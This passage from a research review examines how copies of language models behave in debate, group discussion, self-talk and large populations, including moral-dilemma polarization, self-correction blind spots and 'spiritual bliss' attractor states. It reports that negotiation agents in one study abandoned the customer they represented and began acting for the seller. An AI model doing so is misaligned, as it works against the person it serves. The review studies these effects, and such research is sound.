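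Stronger evidence of lost knowledge comes from 100 cases in which Ministral solved a GSM-Hard problem by revising alone but failed it after debate. In 56 of them, a majority of the ten copies were right before the debate began, so a vote at that point would have given the right answer.

Comparing how often copies fix wrong answers with how often they lose right ones can also mislead, because the two rates are percentages of different totals. After debate on MMLU-Hard, Qwen copies corrected 18.9 percent of their wrong answers and lost 12.9 percent of their right ones. If about 60 percent of the answers were right before debate, the corrections would add 7.6 points to accuracy and the losses would subtract 7.7. The average copy would then be no more accurate than before, although Bertalanič and Fortuna blame the vote for wasting an improvement.

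Qwen copies that read responses from only two others were about as accurate as those that read nine, and on GSM-Hard they agreed almost as much. Raising the temperature from 0.4 to 0.7 made the copies' first answers more varied, but after debate they agreed nearly as much as at 0.4 and were no more accurate than copies that revised alone.

Debate also made the models process 2.1 to 3.4 times as much text as revising alone. On MMLU-Hard, a single Qwen copy with a longer limit and an instruction to check its work was right 66.7 percent of the time. That was six percentage points better than ten copies debating, and it used less than a twentieth of the text.

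### When debate helped

When only a minority holds the right answer, a majority vote will miss it, but exchanging reasons could lead the group to it if the minority's reasoning is easy to check. *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) makes a related case for debate among models that judge the quality of answers. It argues that simple methods such as majority voting can fail even when individual agents are right.

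Bertalanič and Fortuna found that debate most clearly beat both voting and revising alone in a preliminary test of Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode, in which the model writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. On 100 MMLU-Hard questions, the group scored 90 percent after debate, compared with 86 percent in its first vote and 87 percent after revising alone. In the second round, 3.3 percent of the copies' answers changed from wrong to right and only 0.6 percent from right to wrong, so the copies seem to have changed their answers for good reasons. But debate beat revising alone by only three points, on a small set of questions. On GSM-Hard, debate scored 72 percent, slightly below both the first vote and revising alone.

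Batra and colleagues found that debate beat voting by 15 points for Qwen3.5-9B on advanced questions from academic subjects. Much of that gain may come from first answers that the software couldn't read, because Qwen's gain on all knowledge questions was only 1.1 points when the software could read every answer.

Choi and colleagues also found some gains from debate. Debate raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 79.4 to as much as 81.6 percent on professional medicine, and from 83.0 to 85.7 percent on commonsense questions. However, these comparisons had no reflection control.

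Most of this evidence comes from models with 7 to 10 billion parameters. Choi and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-32B on school mathematics, where the vote scored 94.3 percent and the best debate 94.0. In the preliminary test by Bertalanič and Fortuna, the same model scored 58.6 percent on 100 GSM-Hard problems after debate and 63.0 percent after revising alone. No copy lost a right answer in the final round of that debate. But at least one copy was right on only 59.9 percent of the problems after debate, compared with 70.0 percent after revising alone, so agreeing early may have stopped the copies from finding better answers.

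None of these experiments tested a model as strong as Claude Opus 5.5. Debate among its copies could work better if they recognise sound arguments more reliably. But in the Hanabi study, when one copy of Opus 5.5 misread a player, the other two usually did too, so a debate about those cases would seldom have included a copy with the right answer.

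## Do copies move to more extreme positions on values and opinions?

The direct test of group polarization is to have copies of one model discuss a question of value or opinion and compare their average position before and after. Several experiments resemble this test, but in most of them the average moved against the copies' initial lean, the experimenters assigned the copies' opinions, or nobody measured how far the copies would have moved alone.

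### Copies accept more harm after discussion

Copies shift most consistently on moral dilemmas. Keshmirian and colleagues gave these dilemmas to six models: GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and QwQ. Each copy had a name but no assigned opinion or character, so the copies were nearly plain. The study compared solo copies with groups of two and three, which were told to work towards a consensus over six rounds.

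In their statistical model, a coefficient of b means that the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale are e^b times as high in groups as alone. For dilemmas of direct personal harm, the coefficient was 0.594, which multiplies the odds by about 1.8. If 30 percent of solo ratings were above some point, for example, about 44 percent of group ratings would be. On impersonal dilemmas, such as flipping a switch that kills one person and saves several, ratings did not change significantly.

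Pairs and groups of three both gave higher ratings than solo copies, with coefficients of 0.712 and 0.572, and did not differ significantly from each other. If double counting caused the shift, a third copy should have made it larger. But one extra copy is a small change, so this is only weak evidence against double counting.

The models differed considerably. The last column below concerns general statements that endorse harming some people for the benefit of others.

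| Model | Rise in ratings (coefficient) | Odds of a higher rating multiplied by | Rise in agreement with instrumental harm (coefficient) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1.65 | 5.2 | 3.35 |
| Qwen3 | 1.23 | 3.4 | -0.43 (not significant) |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.80 | 2.2 | 1.63 |
| QwQ | 0.69 | 2.0 | 2.61 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.68 | 2.0 | 1.43 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.57 (significant only in threes) | 1.8 | 1.67 |

Earlier experiments found that people also accept such acts more readily in groups. In one experiment, researchers attributed this to greater sensitivity to consequences, with no weakening of moral rules. No single explanation fits all six models. Five became more willing to endorse instrumental harm. Qwen3 did not, although its ratings of the dilemmas rose more than those of most models. Keshmirian and colleagues also report that groups became more impartial between strangers and people close to them.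 That is hard to reconcile with their coefficients for individual models, which show no significant rise in impartiality for any of the six and a significant fall for three.

Discussion sometimes made copies less permissive. On a separate set of dilemmas, Qwen2.5 groups became less accepting of harmful actions, and GPT-4.1 groups became less accepting of harm that someone allows by doing nothing.

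### A shift against the initial lean

On the personal dilemmas, the average solo rating ranged from 2.66 for GPT-4.1 to 3.56 for QwQ. The neutral point was 4, so copies of all six models leaned against these acts before any discussion. A rise in their ratings moved them towards neutral or past it. Group polarization would have made them condemn the acts more strongly, so this is a choice shift in the opposite direction.

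These averages combine many dilemmas, however, so the copies may still have polarized on any acts that solo copies already found acceptable.

Keshmirian and colleagues published one full discussion, which shows how far a pair's ratings can shift. The two copies discussed a dilemma in which an enemy doctor will perform fatal experiments on one of a parent's two children. The parent may choose which child, but if the parent refuses, the doctor will take both. The copies spoke in turn and rated the decision to choose 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 6 and 6. In private afterwards, one rated it 7 and the other 6.

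The pair's first two ratings average 2.5, which is 1.5 points below neutral. Their private ratings average 6.5, which is 2.5 points above it. The pair became more extreme in the everyday sense, but this shift is not group polarization because the pair reversed its initial lean instead of strengthening it.

The copies made their main arguments, that the parent acts under duress and that choosing may save a child, in the first two turns and added few new ones later. The second copy later introduced the idea of "moral resilience", and both then repeated it in nearly every turn as a reason for a higher rating. Several turns end with a rating one point above the last speaker's. This is consistent with both double counting and the habit of going one step further that social comparison theory would predict. A single transcript chosen for publication isn't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

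It is also unclear how much of the rise came from having a partner. Solo copies gave one answer, while each copy in a group had six turns and then a private reflection. The study had no control in which a lone copy reconsidered the dilemma seven times. In the published discussion, one copy went from 6 to 7 in its private reflection without any new argument from its partner, which suggests that another round of thinking alone can raise the rating. Another difference was that only the copies in groups were told to seek a consensus.

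A program that classifies emotion in text labelled 39 percent of the solo arguments as disgust, compared with 19 percent of the group arguments. Less disgust at the act might explain the higher ratings. But the change in tone may partly reflect politeness, because copies in a discussion spend much of each turn complimenting one another. A second program detected approval in 12 percent of the solo arguments and 33 percent of the group arguments.

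### Four agents who lean the same way

*Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* follows the classic human design most closely, adapting the 1969 experiment with French students. The researchers assigned four agents starting positions of 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from -3 to +3, so the group clearly leaned positive at the start, with an average of +1.5. The agents discussed one question until they agreed, and then each gave an individual rating. All four agents in a group ran on the same model, either DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen 3.7 Flash or Gemma 4 26B.

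Across 24 configurations of models and prompt wordings, the average shift was -0.09 points. The standard deviation was 0.56, so if the configurations are independent, a 95 percent interval runs from about -0.33 to +0.15. The groups may have polarized very slightly or moderated by a somewhat larger amount, but a large move towards +3 is very unlikely. In 21 of the 24 discussions, the group's final average was between 1 and 2.

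The researchers then tried to produce polarization by adding a sentence to every agent's profile. Four of the sentences came from explanations of why people polarize and should have increased the shift.

| Added sentence, in substance | Effect on the shift | Established? |
|---|---|---|
| You agree more easily with an argument you haven't heard before | +0.19 | No |
| You would rather give your real opinion than settle in the middle | +0.09 | No |
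| This is a question of fact | -0.03 | No |
| You care about this question | -0.08 | No |
| You don't want to hold the group up | -0.23 | Yes |

Only the last sentence had an established effect on the shift, reducing it as the researchers had predicted. The sentence about giving one's real opinion raised the number of speaking turns from 2.5 to 6.2, but the agents' final ratings still stayed near the middle of the group's range.

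The figure of 2.5 turns limits how much we can conclude from the result. With four agents, at least one usually said nothing before the group agreed. People who shift after a discussion have generally heard several arguments, but these agents can have heard very few. A starting position of 3 also gives an agent no argument that the others could not have produced. Persuasive arguments theory would predict little movement under these conditions, so the experiment doesn't count against it.

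The choice of models may also matter. The researchers tested seven and kept only those whose ordinary discussions left room for ratings to move in both directions, so they would have excluded a model whose groups always finished at +3.

In 12 earlier trial runs with the same starting positions, the agents agreed on a position 0.58 points closer to the centre than their starting average. The individual ratings in the main experiment moved much less. The two results come from different runs, but a group's joint decision may be more moderate than its members' separate ratings, as it was among the selfish players in the German experiment.

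### Agents with firm opinions

Several recent models have also been tested in longer discussions. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) had ten agents discuss government subsidies for electric cars over 20 rounds. All ten ran on the same model but had different one-sentence personas, such as a rural mechanic who doubts that electric cars are practical. After each round, the agents rated six statements, three for subsidies and three against. The software converted the ratings into a position from -1 (against) to +1 (in favour).

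The study included a condition without discussion, in which the personas, questionnaire and number of rounds were the same. Agents could see their own earlier answers but neither wrote nor read statements. This is close to a reflection control, although it also removes the effect of putting one's own view into words.

In the version with the firmest personas, five agents strongly supported subsidies and five strongly opposed them. Without discussion, every agent stayed on its assigned side in all five models tested.

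| Model | Spread after 20 rounds without discussion | Spread after 20 rounds of discussion | Agents still on their assigned side after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.67 | 0.71 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 97% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.58 | 0.39 | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 60% |

The spread is the standard deviation of the ten positions. Discussion brought the Claude Opus 5 agents close to consensus and moved the GPT-5.6 Sol agents much of the way there. The GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash agents stayed split into two camps throughout. These figures come from only three to five runs per model, but the differences between the models are large.

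GPT-4.1's supporters of subsidies moved from an average of +0.67 to +0.91, which looks like polarization within one camp. But the spread among GPT-4.1's agents was even larger when they did not talk, so answering the same questionnaire 20 times in character may be enough to make their answers more extreme. The supporters also heard from five opponents in every round, so this is a poor test of discussion among like-minded agents.

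A second set of personas held less committed views, spaced evenly from -0.8 to +0.8. The spread of views fell from 0.47 to between 0.08 and 0.36 in all six models whose agents discussed the issue. Discussion does not explain all of this convergence, since Claude Opus 5's agents ended with a spread of 0.16 after discussion and 0.14 without it. GPT-4.1's agents converged to 0.34 when they talked but moved apart to 0.60 when they answered alone. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model whose agents ended clearly further apart with discussion (0.36) than without it (about 0.27).

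Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues also tried telling agents which camp they belonged to, describing each camp's position and giving more weight to an agent's own side. Self-categorization theory predicts that such labels will move the camps further apart. GPT-4.1's spread rose from 0.47 to 0.58, which the researchers describe as outright polarization. But the same personas had reached 0.60 with no discussion, so the labels may only have cancelled the moderating effect of talking to the other side.

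The researchers balanced supporters against opponents, so none of these groups had much of an initial lean. The study can therefore show whether two camps merge or stay apart, but it can hardly show group polarization. It does show groups moving towards a position that the model seems to favour. Four of five runs with Gemini 3.7 Flash were best described as all the agents drifting towards a single point, about -0.29, whichever side they had started on. That point is mildly against subsidies, while the assigned positions had averaged 0.

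In another test, all ten agents started at 0 with personas that suggested no side. They remained almost unanimous, with a spread of about 0.03. No camps formed, but the small spread doesn't rule out that all ten moved in the same direction.

### Echo chambers and planted extremists

Earlier simulation studies often reported that language models polarize, by which they usually meant that a group split in two. In *Polarization of Autonomous Generative AI Agents Under Echo Chambers*, Ohagi (2024) had 100 agents discuss whether AI should have human rights. All the agents in a simulation ran on the same model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. At the start, they were evenly split among five opinions, from -2 (AI absolutely must have human rights) to +2 (it absolutely must not). In each of ten rounds, every agent read the opinions of five others and updated its own.

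The software chose those five partners with a formula that favoured more extreme agents on the same side. In the stronger echo chamber, an agent at +1 was about 15 times as likely to meet a given agent at +2 as one at -2. After ten rounds in English, an average of 55 of the 100 GPT-4 agents were at +2 and 45 were at -2. In the weaker echo chamber, an average of 99 ended at +2.

Both groups began with an average of 0, so they had no initial lean to amplify. The split into camps was largely due to the partner formula, which meant that agents mostly read opinions more extreme than their own. The near-unanimous group suggests a preference in the model. So does the effect of language on Ohagi's other topic, whether students with a master's degree should go on to a doctorate. GPT-3.5 agents favoured the doctorate in English but were all neutral in Japanese.

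One result from the experiment could be a sign of group polarization. Ohagi fitted a formula to the GPT-4 agents' changes of opinion in English, in which an agent's new position was roughly 0.72 times its old one plus 0.53 times the average of its partners' positions. If the agent and all its partners are at +1, the formula gives 1.25, so like-minded agents would become more extreme. But the formula is a straight line fitted to a five-point scale, and the experiment had no control in which agents reflected alone, so it can't show whether agents at +1 would have drifted towards +2 without partners.

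Assigned opinions make all such results harder to apply to plain copies. An agent with a persona may change its position because it was persuaded or because the model stopped following the persona. If it doesn't change, the persona may have prevented a shift that a plain copy would have made. In *Towards Simulating Social Influence Dynamics with LLM-based Multi-agents*, agents running on OpenAI's o1-mini moved towards the majority in 3 percent of their opportunities to change position, compared with 19 percent for GPT-4o. The study attributes this to o1-mini's reasoning ability, but an equally plausible explanation is that o1-mini follows a persona more faithfully.

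Planted extremists add another difficulty because they can reverse a population's initial lean, whereas group polarization strengthens it. In *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) put agents instructed never to change their opinions into a population of 104. In a simulated disease outbreak with five extremists, the population's average willingness to be vaccinated fell from 5.3 to about 2.3 on a seven-point scale. All six measured opinions crossed the midpoint in this way.

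It isn't certain that the extremists caused these shifts. In a simulated financial crisis, opinion moved by an average of 2.80 points with one extremist and 2.83 with either five or ten. Either one extremist caused almost the whole shift, or most of it would have happened without any. Chen and colleagues can't tell which, because they compared these results with a survey taken before the agents interacted, not with a population that discussed the crisis without an extremist. The size of the shift also depended on the model. In an election scenario, it was about 2.8 to 2.9 points for GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus, and 0.9 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

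### Starting the same copies on opposite sides

A researcher can distinguish group polarization from a drift towards the side a model already favours by starting copies of that model on opposite sides of a question.

In *Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents*, Piao, Lu and colleagues (2025) paired ChatGPT agents that held the same assigned political opinion and let them exchange messages once. Right-leaning agents sometimes switched to the left, but left-leaning agents did not switch to the right. Because the agents in each pair agreed, neither was giving in to an opponent, and the asymmetry suggests that the model itself leans left.

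Group polarization, however, would appear as moderate agents on both sides becoming more extreme, not as agents switching sides. Piao and colleagues treated changes of opinion in these pairs as inconsistency and reduced them by having agents check their messages and opinions against their assigned position. This check made the left and right camps more equal in their larger simulations. It also discourages any change of opinion, including a move from moderate to extreme, so researchers cannot use it to measure how much agreement amplifies a view.

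A full test would compare average shifts. Suppose some groups start at +1 and others at -1 on a scale from -3 to +3. Let S₊ be the average shift of the groups that start at +1, after subtracting the shift in a reflection control, and let S₋ be the same for those that start at -1. If discussion moves a group by p in the direction of its own lean and by m towards the positive side regardless of its lean, then

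S₊ = m + p and S₋ = m - p,

which gives p = (S₊ - S₋) / 2 and m = (S₊ + S₋) / 2. Here p measures group polarization, and m measures the direction in which discussion moves copies of this model from either side.

| Shift from +1 | Shift from -1 | p | m | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | -0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Group polarization |
| +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Drift towards the model's side |
| +0.6 | -0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | Some of each |
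| -0.4 | +0.4 | -0.4 | 0 | Moderation |

An experimenter who ran only the groups starting at +1 would see nearly the same shift in the first three rows.

The calculation assumes that polarization is equally strong on both sides, but a model might produce more or better arguments for the side it favours. A third set of groups starting at 0 would test this. They have no lean to amplify, so their shift should equal m. If it doesn't, the two effects don't simply add.

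The hardest part is getting copies to start on opposite sides without telling them what to think. One way is to use random sampling. If a researcher asks a model the same question 1,000 times and 10 percent of the answers are on the less common side, the 100 copies that gave those answers can form 25 groups of four. Each copy can then enter a discussion with its own first answer and reasons. Many of these copies would return to the model's usual view if asked again, a form of regression to the mean, but the reflection control would measure that.

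On questions where all the copies agree, sampling won't work. The researcher could instead give some groups documents that favour the proposal and others documents that oppose it. This tests how copies respond to evidence in their context as well as to each other, so the control copies need the same documents. The wording of the question should vary too, because in the simulated message board many of the models' agents moved towards supporting the proposal as the rounds went on. Asking some groups whether a tax should rise and others whether it should stay the same would show whether copies favour the increase or tend to agree with whatever the prompt proposes.

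Small changes to existing experiments could provide partial answers. The experiment by Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues already includes five committed supporters, five committed opponents and a condition without discussion. If each camp talked only among itself, the experiment would become an opposite-sides test, though of personas rather than plain copies.

For plain copies, the dilemma ratings that Keshmirian and colleagues collected may be enough for a first test. A researcher could split the dilemmas into those that solo copies rated below 4 and those they rated above 4, then compare the group ratings for each set. If groups gave higher ratings in both sets, discussion makes these models more permissive whichever way they leaned alone. If groups rated the low set lower and the high set higher, the copies polarized. The researcher should use one part of the solo ratings to sort the dilemmas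 and the rest to measure the shift. Otherwise, dilemmas whose solo ratings were unusually low by chance would appear to rise in groups.

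## What happens when a model criticises or talks only to itself?

The smallest closed group is one model reading its own output, with no other member to supply a missing fact or notice a mistake. Developers hoped a model could still improve its work this way. In Self-Refine, a method published in 2023, a model comments on its own draft, rewrites it and repeats the process. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) recounts later studies, which found that a model's comments were often poor unless someone gave it the right answers, and that models had more trouble finding an error than fixing one once they knew where it was.

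That work mostly couldn't show whether a model missed an error because it lacked the knowledge to spot it or because the error was in its own text.

### The same error under two labels

Tsui separated these explanations by putting the same error in two places. A chat model receives a conversation as a series of turns, labelled to show which are its own. In Tsui's example, the question was 1 + 1 and the false answer was 3. When the model had to continue a turn of its own that already contained this answer, it ended the turn without comment. When the user's message contained both the question and the answer, the model corrected the sum.

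The self-correction blind spot compares how often the model reaches the right answer in the two versions:

blind spot = 1 - (accuracy with the error in the model's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's turn).

On very easy questions, Claude Sonnet 4 gave the right answer 99.7 percent of the time when an error was in the user's message and 42.7 percent of the time when the same error was in the model's own message. Its blind spot, the relative drop in accuracy, was about 57 percent (1 - 0.427/0.997). The average blind spot was 64.5 percent across 14 open models that do not write out long reasoning before they answer, on questions ranging from trivial sums to harder mathematics problems.

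Adding the word "Wait" after the error in the model's turn reduced the blind spot by an average of 89.3 percent. The addition brought several models close to the accuracy of related models trained to reason at length.

| Model | Error in its own turn | Same, with "Wait" added | Related reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| Phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |

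These models could evidently correct many of the errors but did not start to on their own. Every item contained an error, so the figures do not measure how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a right answer.

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training. In the datasets that developers use to teach models to answer questions, the typical example contains no words such as "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction. In two datasets written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 of these words in one and 170 in the other. Further training on 5,306 such examples reduced the blind spot of Llama-3.1-8B by 76 percent. Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none, so the 64.5 percent average probably doesn't describe them well.

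The comparison changes both the apparent author of the error and whether the model has to respond. The model must start a new turn and respond when the error is in the user's message, but it can stop when the error is in its own turn. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate these two differences, so the blind spot doesn't only measure how much a model trusts its own text.

When copies of a model exchange answers, each copy usually receives the others' answers in its prompt, and models correct errors there more readily than errors in their own output. Tsui suggests that systems with several agents may partly avoid the blind spot for this reason.

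### Errors that the model really made

The benefit looks much smaller for errors that models make on their own. Tsui also collected errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, then presented them as the user's. The models reached the right answer in 4.3 to 10.8 percent of cases, depending on the model and the set of problems. Some of the problems were at olympiad level, but leaving those out of one set raised the figures only to between 10.5 and 12.5 percent. A second attempt might have produced some of these corrections anyway.

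The two results differ because a model's own errors are more likely than those of others to involve something it doesn't know or can't work out. A model that knows that 1 + 1 is 2 can correct someone who says 3, but it would seldom make that error itself. Changing the label on the text or passing it to a copy doesn't supply the missing knowledge.

Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AUDIOPROCESSBENCH*, studied real errors that models made when answering questions about sound recordings. They collected 3,872 reasoning traces (records of a model's working) from six models that can process audio. Other language models and human reviewers labelled each step right or wrong, and about 41 percent were wrong. Eleven models then acted as critics and tried to identify the wrong steps.

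All six models that wrote the traces were also among the critics, and four of them judged their own traces less accurately than other models' traces. The deficit was largest for Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Step-Audio-R1, the two best open critics overall. The other two models, Phi-4-Multimodal and Gemma-3n-E4B, did better on their own traces. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model makes similar mistakes when it writes and when it checks. A model that mishears a sound when it answers may well mishear it again when it checks.

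But unlike Tsui's comparison, this one doesn't hold the errors constant. A better model may make subtler errors, which would be hard for any critic to find. Suppose two critics, A and B, receive these scores.

| | On A's traces | On B's traces |
|---|---|---|
| Critic A | 60 | 70 |
| Critic B | 55 | 65 |

Critic A scores 10 points lower on its own traces than on critic B's, and B scores 10 points higher on its own than on A's. But A beats B by five points on both sets, so neither is especially good or bad at judging its own work. A's traces are harder to judge. This difference in difficulty could explain why the two best critics had the largest deficits, since both were also strong at answering the questions, while Phi-4-Multimodal was weak at both tasks. To find out whether a model is especially bad at judging its own errors, researchers would need to compare its score on its own traces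 with the scores of equally good critics on the same traces.

### Where two copies end up

When two copies of a model talk, each reads the other's messages as if they came from a user. Without a task or outside information, their conversation is still close to one model reading its own output. Researchers have found that such conversations often reach similar end states, which they call attractors. In mathematics, an attractor is a state that a process tends to reach from many starting points.

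Anthropic, which develops Claude, reported the best-known case of a model talking to itself in its 2025 system card, a document on the capabilities and risks of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. According to the summary in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026), at least 90 percent of conversations between Claude instances followed the same course. The instances discussed philosophical questions, then thanked each other profusely, and finally exchanged symbols and a very small range of words. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. IFLScience's *The Spiritual Bliss Attractor* adds that the state also appeared within 50 turns in about 13 percent of tests that assigned the models roles, some of them harmful.

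Where the conversation ends up depends on the model. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* summarises later tests in which seven Claude models each had 200 conversations with themselves, with instructions such as "You may act freely in this open-ended context". Consciousness was the most common topic for both Sonnet 4 (about 72 percent of conversations) and Opus 4 (about 35 percent). Opus 4.6 most often discussed whether it was merely performing, and Haiku 4.5 the conversation itself.

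Models from other companies can reach the same state as Opus 4. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026), copies of each of seven models exchanged 60 messages, starting with "Hello!". A language model then classified the stages of each conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached the spiritual or symbolic stages within the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly didn't. The prompt encouraged open-ended exploration, so these conversations differ from those that copies would have while working on a task.

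Ko and Geiping had two copies of a model debate each of 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, one as a supporter and the other as an opponent. As in the studies of open-ended requests, a program converted every message into a list of numbers, in this case 384. The researchers subtracted the average for each topic so that debates would not look different merely because their subjects differed. The endpoint of a debate is the list of numbers for its final message.

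Messages from different models began in roughly the same region and moved apart as the debates went on. To measure how distinct a model's endpoints were, Ko and Geiping divided their average squared distance from the nearest other model's endpoints by their average squared distance from their own centre. They treat a score above 1 as evidence that a model has its own region, and scores ranged from 1.50 to 4.08.

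That threshold is too low, because the score can never fall below 1. Suppose two models each end at -1 half the time and at +1 the other half. Each has a spread of 1, and the average squared distance between their endpoints is (0 + 4 + 4 + 0) / 4 = 2, so the score is 2 even though both models have the same distribution of endpoints.

Repeated runs are better evidence. When the researchers ran selected debates three times, each model returned to a similar region. The models also separated when both copies had a neutral "discussant" role, so the instruction to argue did not create the pattern. The regions partly reflect style. Claude Haiku 4.5 often commented on the conversation itself, Grok 4.1 disagreed most, and Nemotron's copies were forceful but rarely contradicted each other.

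### Pairs of different models and lost roles

When Ko and Geiping paired different models, the two models' endpoints were usually closer together than when each talked to its own copy. The distance was 23.6 percent smaller on average across 17 pairs. It shrank by 68 percent between GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano but grew slightly between Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash.

In mixed pairs, one model often influenced the other more. On average, GPT-4.1 nano moved about two-thirds of the way towards where its partner ended up when talking to itself, while Claude Haiku 4.5 moved about a quarter of the way. Haiku's partners also began to comment more on the conversation. All the models moved away from the line between the two original endpoints too, by roughly 0.7 to 0.9 times the distance between those endpoints. A mixed pair therefore doesn't simply compromise between its members' usual behaviour, although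 some of this sideways movement may be ordinary variation between runs.

This kind of influence can be costly in a negotiation. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had a customer's agent and a seller's agent negotiate over hotel rooms, cars or supplies. In roughly 5 to 70 percent of conversations, depending on the model and the type of sale, one agent abandoned its role and talked like the other. This began on average at turn 7.6. In one conversation, the customer's agent started offering a package as if it worked for the hotel, and the hotel's agent accepted it.

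Telling the agent to represent only the customer reduced the problem but did not remove it. Models set to reason before replying lost their role in 32.8 percent of conversations, and other models did so in 37.7 percent. Requiring agents to state their role in every message worked better and cut the rate to about 9 percent in the models tested.

Most of these pairs combined different models, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether copies are especially vulnerable. The agents also may not have been copying their partners. Customer agents lost their role more often than seller agents, whereas a general tendency to imitate should affect both roles about equally. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that training emphasises the business's side of such conversations. If so, a customer agent that starts to sell rooms may be returning to its usual helpful role. This would partly be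 a drift towards the model's own habits, as in conversations between copies.

### Drift towards an endpoint is not always polarization

These conversations resemble group polarization in that the copies drift in a repeatable direction without new information from outside. The mechanism could also be similar. Ko and Geiping cite one explanation, that each copy replies in a slightly more positive tone than its partner used, so a small bias grows with every turn. A pair that began mildly friendly and ended ecstatic would have polarized on a scale from hostile to affectionate.

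Starting copies on opposite sides, as in the test described earlier, would show whether the conversation amplifies the initial lean. If it does, a pair that began mildly hostile would become more hostile. If the model instead has an attractor, that pair would also end in rapture. Most conversations between Claude instances started neutral or friendly, so they can't distinguish the two possibilities. Some conversations in the tests with harmful roles also ended in spiritual bliss, which hints at an attractor. Opening some conversations with a curt or hostile message would test this more directly.

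Much of what researchers measured also has no neutral point. A conversation that goes from "Hello!" to spiral symbols has changed a great deal, but it did not start out leaning towards mysticism. The 384 numbers in Ko and Geiping's study can show that two messages differ, but not that one is more extreme.

In their discussions between neutral copies, each copy did rate its support for the proposal on a suitable scale, from 1 to 5, after every turn. Grok 4.1's ratings stayed above the midpoint and Claude Haiku 4.5's stayed below it, but neither model became steadily more extreme. This is direct evidence against strong polarization between two copies, although the published curves appear to combine all 20 topics, so stronger support on some could cancel out stronger opposition on others.

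Lopez-Sola and colleagues found that models' opinions can shift after a conversation even without any argument about them. They gave six of the models questionnaires with and without the conversation in context. The models rated the world as better, safer, more interesting and more alive when the conversation was included. Their scores without it were below the average of 5,171 people on all four measures, so the conversation made their answers more like people's. Whether any model polarized depends on which side of the scale's midpoint it started on.

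The prompt inviting open-ended exploration accounts for part of this shift, but the full conversation changed more answers than the prompt alone. The study did not include a single model writing an equally long text by itself, so we can't tell whether the second copy mattered. A model may reach a stable endpoint without a partner. In an earlier experiment that Ko and Geiping describe, repeatedly paraphrasing a text eventually produced a loop between two versions.

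## What do large populations of copies settle on?

Two copies can drift together over many turns, but a large population can turn a slight preference into near-unanimity much faster. Suppose 55 percent of a population start with answer A and 45 percent with B. In each round, every copy looks at three peers picked at random and adopts the answer that most of them hold. If a share p of the population holds A, the chance that a copy sees a majority for A is

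p³ + 3p²(1 - p) = 3p² - 2p³.

With p at 0.55, this is 0.575. Putting each result back into the formula gives the next round.

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share holding A | 55% | 57.5% | 61.1% | 66.4% | 73.7% | 82.9% | 92.3% | 98.3% | 99.9% |

If B counts as -1 and A as +1, the population's average went from +0.1 to almost +1. No copy learned anything about A or B, so conformity alone produced both convergence and group polarization. But the scale has only two positions, so no individual copy ended up with a more extreme view than any copy held at the start.

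How much A's lead over B grows depends on how strongly copies follow the majority. In the first round, the lead grew from 10 points to 15. If half the copies had ignored their peers and tossed a coin, the lead would have fallen to 7.5 points and kept shrinking. If each copy had adopted the answer of one random peer, the lead would on average have stayed at 10.

### Agreeing on a meaningless label

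De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, measured how strongly language models follow a majority. *Science Advances* published the study in 2026, but the figures here come from the April 2025 preprint.

All the agents in a group ran on the same model. Half started with one meaningless label, such as k, and half with another, such as z. The software picked an agent at random, showed it a list of the other agents and their labels, and asked it to choose which label to support. It repeated this until the agents had answered an average of about ten times each. The agents had no memory, exchanged no reasons and got no reward for agreeing. The software also swapped the labels at random to cancel out any preference for a particular letter.

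Let m be the share of agents with the first label minus the share with the second. For nine of the ten models, the chance that an agent picks the first label is close to

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1],

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from -1 to +1. The number β is the majority force. The formula gives these chances for an agent choosing between a more popular and a less popular label.

| Majority force | Picks a label with 60% support | Picks a label with 100% support |
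|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 88% |
| 2 | 69% | 98.2% |
| 3.5 | 80% | 99.9% |

At a majority force of 1, agents roughly preserve a small lead for one label. Below 1, the lead shrinks until it disappears. Above 1, agents enlarge the lead, so a group that starts evenly split will move towards one label as soon as chance puts that label ahead.

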